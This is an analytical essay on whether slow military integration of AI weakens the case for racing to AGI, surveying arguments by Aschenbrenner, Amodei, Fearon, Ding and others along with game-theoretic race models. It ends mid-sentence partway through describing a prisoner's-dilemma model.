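# What slow military integration of AI implies for arms-race arguments about AGI

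## The security case for racing to AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. According to the racing argument, a state should build AGI as fast as it can because a rival that built it first would threaten its security. The head of a leading AI company, a former OpenAI employee and a US congressional commission have each made a version of this argument. In most versions, the United States should race to build AGI before China does. A common reply is that armed forces need years or decades to turn a new technology into usable power, so building it first matters less.

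That reply rests on the idea of diffusion, the spread of a technology through an organisation, an economy or a military after its invention. Medicine is a familiar example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory pipeline. For most of that time the drug exists but almost nobody can take it. Armed forces face a similar delay, called the adoption lag, between an AI capability existing and a military being able to use it to affect outcomes. A navy with software that could pick out submarines in sonar recordings would still have to install it on ships, train crews to judge when to trust it and rewrite its patrol plans.

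The racing argument also depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough for one state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination", which is far more than a state needs to win a war or bargain from a stronger position.

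### The premises

People who favour racing seldom lay their reasoning out in full. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct it in order to criticise it. With one of their assumptions split in two, the argument runs as follows:

1. AGI is technically achievable soon.
2. AGI yields decisive military or economic power to a state that controls it while its rivals do not.
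3. The first state to build AGI gains that power before its rivals can respond.
4. A rival is already racing to AGI, or will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat AGI's power and the timing of that power as a single assumption, but slow adoption affects the timing far more than the power. They also list the assumption that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains the advantage. Few people on either side dispute this, since calling the advantage "decisive" already largely implies it. They define AGI as systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is a higher bar than usual.

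*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the leader in AI could achieve world domination. In this view, AI systems would first take over AI research. Each advance would speed up the next, so even a small lead would widen until nobody could close it. The leader would then turn its AI to military research and production. The results might include coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to end mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which any attacker expects to be destroyed in return. Finally, the leader would shut down every other AI programme, by force or by threat, making its position permanent. The doctrine assumes that the operators of a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, can keep it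 under control.

The strategic logic that follows is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give it these payoffs, where only the ranking of the numbers matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 for each | 0 for the state, 4 for the rival |
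| State races | 4 for the state, 0 for the rival | 2 for each |

If its rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 4 from racing and 3 from restraint; if its rival races, it gets 2 from racing and 0 from restraint. Both states therefore race, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs make racing look better than it is. They argue that hurried development raises the odds of several catastrophes, including loss of control over AI and nuclear instability, and they cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. That change alone does not make restraint the better choice, since 1 is still more than 0. Their case also depends on the claims that the prize for winning is less certain than it looks and that a state's own conduct affects whether its rival races.

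Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that debates about racing usually bundle four theses together. The theoretical thesis is only that AI capable of giving a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible. The beneficial hegemony thesis is that it would be good if the United States were the country that got it. The practical thesis is that the United States can build such AI in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment. The race optimality thesis is that trying to build it is America's best bet, even after allowing for how rivals would react. Someone can accept the theoretical thesis and still think racing is a mistake.

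Mateusz doubts the practical thesis, partly because a country can be much stronger than an opponent and still be unable to impose its will on it. The United States was far more powerful than its adversaries in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but Mateusz says it failed in all three. A more extreme example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where a small population with stone-age tools has met every attempt at contact with violence. Mateusz admits that the comparison is loose, since industrial states have little to gain from the island. This objection is separate from the adoption lag because it would apply even to an army that could absorb AI overnight.

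### Who has made the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes this case most forcefully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a country that fell behind in superintelligence could not make up the difference elsewhere, as it could with stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, because states that had superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't".

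Aschenbrenner's main evidence is an analogy with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and well-prepared defences, yet a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner puts coalition losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He supposes that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year would yield at least ten years of progress, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's in 1991. He adds that if AI research sped up sharply enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

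On this view, nuclear weapons would offer no protection, because better sensors could find submarines and tiny drones could sabotage launchers. Aschenbrenner also dismissed the hope of an early treaty as "fanciful", because he thought the temptation to break out of it would be too great. He gave safety as another reason to be ahead, since a six-month pause to check a country's systems would use up a two-month lead but not a two-year one. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that looser export controls and commercial deals departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

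Amodei reached a similar conclusion in milder language. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in "powerful AI", Amodei's term for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The coalition would control the supply chain, scale up quickly and deny authoritarian states advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, quotes the core of the plan, which was to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)". The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for countries that supported the coalition. Amodei hoped the lead might last, creating an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept the upper hand they had at that time.

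The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, went further that November. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* listed AGI first among its ten key recommendations, urging Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The report defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

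The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with matching funding, for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to assign AI-related items a "DX" rating, which would give the project national priority. Both measures help the country acquire AGI but don't address how the armed forces would then use it. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the report cited no evidence that China's government meant to develop AGI for a decisive advantage. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, has since told a House committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

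The commission extended the same reasoning a year later, warning that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In November 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party stated that both governments "treat leadership in AI as a national security priority" (ChinaTechNews, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*, 2026). That statement is weaker than the claim the racing argument depends on, because a government can want to lead in AI, as it might in shipbuilding or semiconductors, without believing that the first to AGI takes everything.

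Amodei's language has hardened. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei suggested powerful AI could be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. In his June essay on policy, he calls AI "likely to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation", and expects powerful AI if existing trends hold for only another year or two. He pictures a data centre as a country of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He suggests that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He still proposes the coalition as the remedy, but it now includes provisions for mutual defence and would admit less naturally aligned countries that meet its standards.

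### From having AGI to having power in time

Militaries could be slow to adopt AI even if AGI arrives next year, a rival is racing to build it, and it eventually transforms war. A long adoption lag would mainly weaken the premise that the first state to build AGI gains decisive power before its rivals can respond.

Both comparisons leave out that step. In 1991 the coalition's forces had already trained with their guided bombs, tank sights and stealth aircraft, and Amodei's Marines already know how to fire their rifles. These are examples of a usable lead, which is how long before its rival a state fields a working military use of a capability. A state that has just trained the first AGI has a capability lead, meaning that it reached the capability first, but its army may not have changed yet.

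In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives two answers to the problem of slow military integration. He concedes that there are "many frictions that could slow things down", but expects automated labour and robot factories to multiply weapons production too, which would shorten the lag. He also argues that the first superintelligences might be enough to settle a conflict "even before being broadly deployed", through hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or engineered pathogens. If so, it would matter little how long an army takes to retrain its brigades. Amodei worries in his essay that drug regulators will hold up AI's benefits for years, but his passage on military power mentions no comparable delay.

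A long lag in military adoption delays when states can field AGI, but it changes one state's lead over another only if their lags differ. Suppose one state builds AGI a year before its rival. If both militaries need three years to adopt it, the first state fields it in year three and the rival in year four, so the lead is still one year. If the rival's military needs only two years, both field it in year three and the lead disappears. If the first state's military needs five years, the rival fields it first.

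The delay also matters because the trailing state can act during it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. They report that most estimates put the companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most capable states. A state that feared subjugation might also turn to sabotage or strikes on data centres. They also suspect that no single advance in capability would confer dominance. A decisive advantage might require being many steps ahead, for example at capability level 30 when the rival is at 15. A longer lag gives the rival more time to close a gap of that size, but it also gives the leader more time to widen it, which believers in self-accelerating AI research expect to happen.

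In the payoff table, a lag would lower the 4 that a lone racer gets and raise the 0 that a lone abstainer gets. Racing would still be each state's best choice, whatever the other did, unless the lag pushed the lone racer's payoff below that of mutual restraint or the lone abstainer's above that of a mutual race.

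## The argument from slow military adoption and who makes it

A state that builds AGI first has a capability lead, but its armed forces still have to turn it into a usable lead. According to the adoption-lag argument, a long adoption lag weakens the racing argument and leaves more time for coordination. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A new AI capability adds to military power only after a force has built it into equipment, tested it, trained people to use it and changed its plans to suit.
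2. Armed forces need years or decades to do this.
3. AGI would not remove most of that work.
4. The first state to build AGI therefore could not use it decisively straight away.
5. In the meantime, rivals could build or steal their own AGI, find countermeasures or negotiate.
6. Being first is therefore worth less than the racing argument assumes, and states have more time to agree on limits.

The first two steps describe how armed forces behave, so they can be tested against past cases. Step 3 is a forecast, and Aschenbrenner rejects it because he expects automation to shorten the lag. Step 5 works only if the rival's lag isn't much longer than the leader's, a condition made precise in formal models.

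People who accept most of these steps still disagree about what to do. Some conclude that states have less reason to hurry to build AGI and more room for restraint. Others want the United States to run an "adoption race", a race to put AI to use fastest rather than to invent AGI first.

### Why adoption might be slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, such as large language models, developing products that use those methods, and people deciding to use the products. Each happens at its own pace, and they expect the whole process to take decades.

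Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines, which also required them to hire and train workers differently.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. Military software trained on exercises could fail similarly if the exercises contained clues that a real enemy would not provide.

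Many people can also use a technology without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast, because people and institutions would still have to change. They made much the same point with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, while expecting AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

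"AI as Normal Technology" takes its evidence on speed from hospitals, factories and offices. It lists arms races among the risks it analyses, alongside accidents, misuse and misalignment, and argues that treating AI as a normal technology leads to different remedies from treating it as a humanlike intelligence. But armed forces could adopt AI more slowly than civilians, because a peacetime army has few chances to find out how a system performs in war. They could also adopt it faster, because a state fighting for survival will accept risks that a hospital can't, and AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war suggests that some military uses spread quickly.

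### Distance, delay and ceiling

Critics of the racing argument often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The distance claim is that AGI is far off. The delay claim is that AGI's military benefits will arrive long after AGI does. The ceiling claim is that these benefits are limited, so that even a state that had fully adopted AGI could not dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

Suppose a navy hopes to use AGI to hunt submarines. If nobody builds AGI until 2050, the distance claim is right. If somebody builds it in 2028 but the navy can't use it at sea until 2040, the delay claim is right, and this is the only one of the three that is an adoption-lag argument. If the navy has it working by 2029 but enough enemy submarines survive to destroy the country's cities, the ceiling claim is right.

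The claim that superintelligence is far off has held up least well. An article in Lawfare argued that a later arrival of superintelligence would change what governments should do, and noted that surveyed AI researchers did not expect a 50% chance of full labour automation until the 2100s. The defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also relied partly on this claim in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). They thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon because the best language models still had many of the weaknesses they had in 2022, including shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory.

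A year later, that description of AI's reasoning was out of date. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners criticised AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* but accepted that AI could now solve major mathematical problems. This ability doesn't amount to AGI, but it makes the assumption that AGI is far off a poor basis for policy. The claim that military adoption will be slow doesn't depend on that assumption, because an army could be just as slow to absorb an AGI that arrived next year.

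### Less reason to hurry

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, draws the conclusion about restraint most directly in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. He expects AGI to bring real military advantages but thinks the advantage of getting it first is smaller than people assume. He argues that, to the extent policymakers agree, they will have limited reason to pursue AGI in secret or at great speed, and wars to stop a rival from getting it should be unlikely.

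Most of Weisiger's reasons concern limits on the military advantage AGI could provide, rather than delays in adopting it. Opponents in war try to be unpredictable, so even a perfect planner would lose some of the time. Germany defeated France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had realised sooner and moved forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the advancing army. Weisiger says an AGI might have identified the best available gamble, but it could still have failed. He thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyber operations, but even there it would have no reliable way into systems physically disconnected from outside networks.

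Two of Weisiger's points involve time. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and netting, and he expects enemies to concentrate on destroying any system that gives one side a large advantage. An army using AGI would have to keep replacing its losses, and how fast it could do so would limit how much AGI helped. He also expects the first military AGIs to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find and exploit. Either problem would make an early lead less useful. But Weisiger doesn't estimate how long armed forces would take to adopt AGI, and most of his case would stand even if they took only a few months.

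Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, come closer to the delay claim. They write about superintelligence rather than AGI because it offers the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. They argue that superintelligence would provide such an advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and also undermined nuclear deterrence. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably develop and spread their own AI and stay roughly level. They add that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading it through the economy rather than by building it first.

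The racing argument has to meet this condition, and Katzke and Futerman don't predict whether it will. For the rest of the paper, they assume that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive advantage and argue that racing would still be self-defeating. A rival that expected to lose its independence might attack before the project was finished. In theory, developers would also be most likely to lose control of the system during the sudden jump in capability needed for dominance. If they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power at home.

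On these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it expects the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. They therefore reject the racing argument whether AI's military effects are gradual or sudden, because reaching AGI first would bring little advantage in the first case and the race would be too dangerous in the second.

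The first half of that answer supports less restraint than it seems to. In the gradual case, rivals keep level because they keep developing and adopting AI themselves. A leading state can take some comfort from this, since a setback of a few months would not be fatal. But a trailing state can't conclude that it is safe to stop, because if it gave up on AI while its rival spent ten years absorbing AGI, it would still eventually end up far behind.

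### A limit that would survive instant adoption

The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest ceiling argument, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He uses "AGI" unusually broadly, to mean anything from existing AI models to superintelligence, because people have made claims about military revolutions for systems across that range. He argues that AGI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability, the condition in which nuclear-armed states can destroy each other's cities whatever happens on the battlefield.

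Before nuclear weapons existed, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do the kind of damage these weapons can do. Fearon compares wars between great powers in that period to wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side with more at stake can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

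An AGI could remove this protection by enabling either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and it would depend on thousands of pieces of equipment and human actions going right. If an attack had 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, the chance of all of them succeeding would be only about 37%. A real plan could tolerate some failures, but no one could rehearse it against the actual enemy, so Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate its chances of success.

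The target could add decoys to make an attack harder. It could also disconnect its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks to limit the threat from hacking. A cyberattack that still reached the command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical force or overthrow the government.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and an attacker could send them in large numbers among decoys. A state could also deliver warheads by smuggling small devices into an enemy's cities or releasing uncrewed submarines near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon thinks it is doing so partly because of worries about American missile defences. He allows one exception, an AGI that could control people's minds, but says it would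 create problems much bigger than the nuclear one.

None of these obstacles comes from slow procurement, poor training or outdated doctrine. A state that could build and deploy overnight everything its AGI designed would still have to find every submarine at once, carry out an attack it had never tested and stop warheads arriving by routes it had not thought of. Fearon's argument would therefore hold even if adoption were instant, and evidence that armies adopt AI slowly does not support it.

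The target's speed still matters. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces, and that the target's politics and organisation would affect how quickly it responded. If the attacker adopted AGI overnight and the target took years to disperse its weapons, the period in between could be dangerous. He thinks a planned first strike would be unlikely even then, because leaders would seldom see enough to gain from it. He worries more about each side fearing the other's attack during a crisis. Aschenbrenner disputes the ceiling itself. Their disagreement is largely about whether hiding nuclear weapons will remain easier than finding them.

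The ceiling also doesn't protect countries without nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers may not risk nuclear war over territory that matters less to them. Fearon says AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He thinks time lags could matter in conventional conflicts like this, because defenders would need time to adjust or to acquire the same capability.

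Fearon also argues, separately from his nuclear argument, that there will almost always be a lag between an AGI's idea and its military use, because engineering, production and training take time. A brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, and people with conflicting interests would have to make thousands of small decisions about how to build and use it. He infers that AGI's most important military effects may depend on which state uses it to make its defence industry much more efficient. Although Fearon sees little reason to race to AGI, this inference is close to the case for racing to adopt it.

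### The case for an adoption race

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how new technologies affect the balance of power, makes that case in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work on defence. Ding argues that US national security circles see the competition with China as a sprint that will end within a few years, when one country introduces AGI. He expects something more like a marathon, in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies and societies. Most of his paper sets out how the United States should do that. Ding told ChinaTalk in an interview that revolutionary technologies had often taken four or five decades to spread through society and have the expected effects.

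The defence publication War on the Rocks calls people who take this view "marathoners" and says Chinese policy arguably endorses it too. Horowitz and Kahn use the same image. They point out that Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, but most homes did not have power outlets until many years later, and no single country or company captured the world electricity market. The German inventor Nicolaus Otto invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American firm Ford became the most prominent early leader in cars because of its advances in production.

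Both examples support delay, and the second also suggests that the inventor's country may not be the main winner, but neither shows that being slow is safe. Horowitz and Kahn want the US government to train its employees to use AI, modernise its data systems and probably spend billions of dollars on procurement over several years, especially for the Pentagon. A commentary from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise argued that the greatest long-term benefits will go to countries that can get from invention to widespread use. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, applied this to the armed forces, arguing that the US military needs the newest models less than it needs models that it has certified, tested and built into its operational systems.

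Others accept that there is a race to AGI but see it as one of several. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and another to integrate AI into national security organisations. A country could therefore develop the most advanced AI and still lose the race to integrate it, which affects its armed forces most directly.

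Jackson's (2026) RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, discusses the five races and treats Ding's sprint and marathon as consecutive stages. In Jackson's account, a country might sprint to advanced AI, but the benefits would then build up gradually. Accidents, misuse and disruption would also cause losses. The eventual winner would be the country that accumulated the largest benefits after subtracting those losses, which might not be the country that reached advanced AI first.

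Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that starts later but manages AI accidents slightly better, so its costs are 5% lower. If AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year and costs the leader 95, the leader gains 5 a year and the runner-up, with costs of 90.25, gains 9.75. A runner-up that starts three years late overtakes the leader in total gains a little over six years after the leader began. The result depends heavily on costs being nearly as large as benefits. If the leader's costs were 50 instead of 95, the runner-up, still with 5% lower costs, would not catch up until 63 years after the leader began.

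Jackson's comparison also assumes that the leader can't use its head start to stop the runner-up from catching up. He explicitly sets aside scenarios in which the first mover gains a massive and lasting advantage. Those are the scenarios that worry Aschenbrenner and others who favour racing to AGI. The example therefore shows how a slow payoff could help a latecomer, but not that the payoff will be slow.

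In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, partly by preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. They do not propose winning the race to advanced AI or slowing it down. According to Jackson, one possibility the strategy hedges against is that AGI's benefits will appear slowly or unevenly.

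### Why the two conclusions pull apart

A state could in principle hold back from AGI while putting existing AI to use as quickly as possible, but the policies for the two overlap. Horowitz and Kahn don't want the pursuit of AGI to come at the expense of adopting existing AI, but they say that some of the best policies for leading in AI now, such as federal investment in technology and continued spending on power infrastructure, would also bring more advanced systems sooner. A government that took their advice might therefore reach AGI earlier, even if it put less emphasis on AGI.

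An adoption race could also shorten the delay that advocates of restraint are counting on. Suppose the Pentagon cut its adoption lag from ten years to two by training its staff, repairing its data systems and learning to certify new models quickly. If AGI then arrived, much of the preparation for using it would already be done. China would have less time to respond or negotiate, and more reason to fear an American lead. The same would be true for the United States if China adopted AI faster.

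The two conclusions therefore depend on different beliefs about whether governments can shorten the lag. People who favour an adoption race think they can, and that the country that shortens it most will gain an advantage. The argument that slow adoption is a reason for restraint holds only if the lag stays long even while governments spend heavily to reduce it.

Doubts about how AGI would produce military power don't necessarily lead to restraint. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why people treat that advantage as decisive when manufacturing, logistics and deployment also matter. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues.

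## Formal models of when a lag weakens the case for racing

Whether slow adoption weakens the case for racing depends on whose military is slow. The first state fields a working military use when its own adoption lag is over. Its rival does so only after the capability lead and then the rival's lag have passed. Subtracting one date from the other gives:

usable lead = capability lead + (rival's lag − own lag)

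If the answer is negative, the rival fields first.

If both militaries take equally long to integrate AGI, the delay doesn't change the length of the leader's head start. Suppose the first state reaches AGI six months before its rival and both militaries need five years to field it. The first state fields its system after 60 months and the rival after 66, so the lead is still six months. If the rival's military needs only four years, it fields its system after 54 months, six months before the first state, despite reaching AGI later.

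An American head start would be worth more if the Chinese military were slow to adopt AI and less if the American military were, so general evidence that armed forces are slow can't settle whether a lag weakens the case for racing. Horowitz made the first point in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, a 2018 article about narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks). It argues that the first country to use a technology keeps its edge when the technology spreads slowly, and that being first matters less when rivals can adopt it quickly.

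The formula treats AGI as a single fixed capability, but the leader would probably keep improving its AI during the lag. If each new version took both sides five years to field, the leader would stay six months ahead with every version, and the value of that lead would depend on how fast the technology was advancing. At the pace Aschenbrenner supposes, six months would bring at least as much progress as five years at the old rate. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar tenfold speed-up in research on undersea sensing.

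The formula also assumes that both states eventually succeed in turning AGI into power. CNAS (2026) notes that this could sometimes prove unworkable. In that case the first state would have no usable lead, however early it built AGI.

### When nobody knows the lags

Neither government would know in advance how long its own military would take to integrate AI, let alone how long its rival's would take. The value of a capability lead depends more on this uncertainty than on the average length of the lags.

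Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the two lags are independent and normally distributed with the same average. The difference between them averages zero, and its standard deviation is √2 times that of each lag. If each lag has a standard deviation of 24 months, the difference has one of about 34 months. A six-month capability lead is small by comparison and gives the leader only about a 57% chance of fielding first. If each lag has a standard deviation of 2 months, the chance is about 98%.

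| Standard deviation of each lag | Leader fields first | Leader fields more than 18 months ahead | Rival fields more than 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 98% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 12 months | 64% | 24% | 8% |
| 24 months | 57% | 36% | 24% |

These percentages would be the same whether the average lag were five years or twenty. The length still matters indirectly if long programmes are harder to predict than short ones, which seems likely.

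The adoption-lag argument holds up in the bottom row, where the time needed to use AGI could vary by years and a lead of a few months in reaching it therefore matters little. A state that gave up its whole six-month lead would lower its chance of fielding first only from 57% to 50%, and it would need a six-year capability lead to raise that chance to 98%.

But the bottom row is also the most worrying for a cautious government. A state six months behind in AGI could expect to be about six months behind in using it if lags were predictable, but with unpredictable lags it has a 36% chance of being more than 18 months behind. Catching up in AGI would lower that chance only to 30%, so the state might do better to spend the money on adoption, although a government that feared defeat might well spend on both.

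The result depends on the lags being independent. If both militaries were waiting for a solution to the same technical problem, such as unreliable models, their lags would tend to be long or short together. With a correlation of 0.9 between the lags, the leader's chance of fielding first would rise from 57% to about 71%.

### Copying a lead and using it in time

A rival can also shrink the leader's advantage by copying. Stealing the model shortens the capability lead however quickly armies adopt AI, but a long lag gives the rival more integration work to copy as well. If the first state spends five years finding out which tasks its AGI can handle reliably, a rival with good spies can skip many of the failed experiments. Each month the rival saves this way shortens the usable lead by a month. Spying helps less if the lag comes from building factories, because the rival still has to build its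 own.

Horowitz expects commercial technologies to spread faster than purely military ones. Merchants' demand for fast freight helped spread railways around the world, which made it hard for any country to keep a military advantage from them. Stealth technology has no comparable civilian market, and few states have been able to copy it. AI could spread quickly or slowly, because a trained algorithm is software, which spreads easily, but training one can take very expensive hardware.

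A usable lead must also last long enough for the leader to exploit it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the winner's ability to turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage as a key issue. If a state is six months ahead in fielding AI-controlled drones but needs a year to build enough of them and win a war, its rival's drones will arrive halfway through. But six months would be more than enough for a cyberattack that disabled the rival's command network in a week.

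A RAND model compares rival blocs by how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. In some scenarios, an early lead can grow because the best AI directly speeds up further AI research. In others, it can grow because widespread deployment earns returns that pay for more investment. Under other conditions, the blocs converge. Slow adoption would hold back the returns from deployment, but it would do less to slow AI research inside the companies that build the models.

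### Models in which AGI ends the race

Most formal models of AI races have no separate stage for adoption. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model how much safety competing teams would sacrifice to build the first AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the project succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

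A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Reducing safety improves a team's odds of beating its rivals, but it also raises the risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If e falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

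In the model, the payoffs arrive as soon as somebody builds the AI. An adoption lag could change the result only by lowering enmity, e, for instance by giving the loser time to catch up or defend itself. If both sides had the same lag and the loser couldn't use the time, losing would be just as bad but happen later. Enmity would then fall only to the extent that governments care less about distant defeats than about immediate ones.

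More information makes this race more dangerous. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so it takes fewer precautions when its lead is small. In the example with e equal to 1, this information raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. An agreement that let rivals inspect each other's laboratories could therefore increase the danger if it revealed that they were almost level.

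*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for slow adoption more directly. In its model, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The "winner's advantage" ranges from 0 to 1 and partly reflects how fast winning turns into military advantage. The model expresses the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

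In their formulas, a smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. For two evenly matched states, at the lower of the two plotted levels of technological uncertainty, a state in a winner-take-all race prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival only when the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.8. When the rival is racing, the same change lowers the threshold for pausing from 8.9 to 5.9, which is still very high. A lag that shrank the prize would make a mutual pause easier to keep, but a state would still have much less reason to pause alone than to pause with its rival.

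### When a shared lag still matters

Equal lags leave the usable lead unchanged, but they can still change its present value. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model in which this happens. The paper defines AGI as a sharp break from existing AI. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build AGI receives A, a present value that includes the later benefits of adoption, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both also lose c because of the extra risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of building AGI first.

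The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

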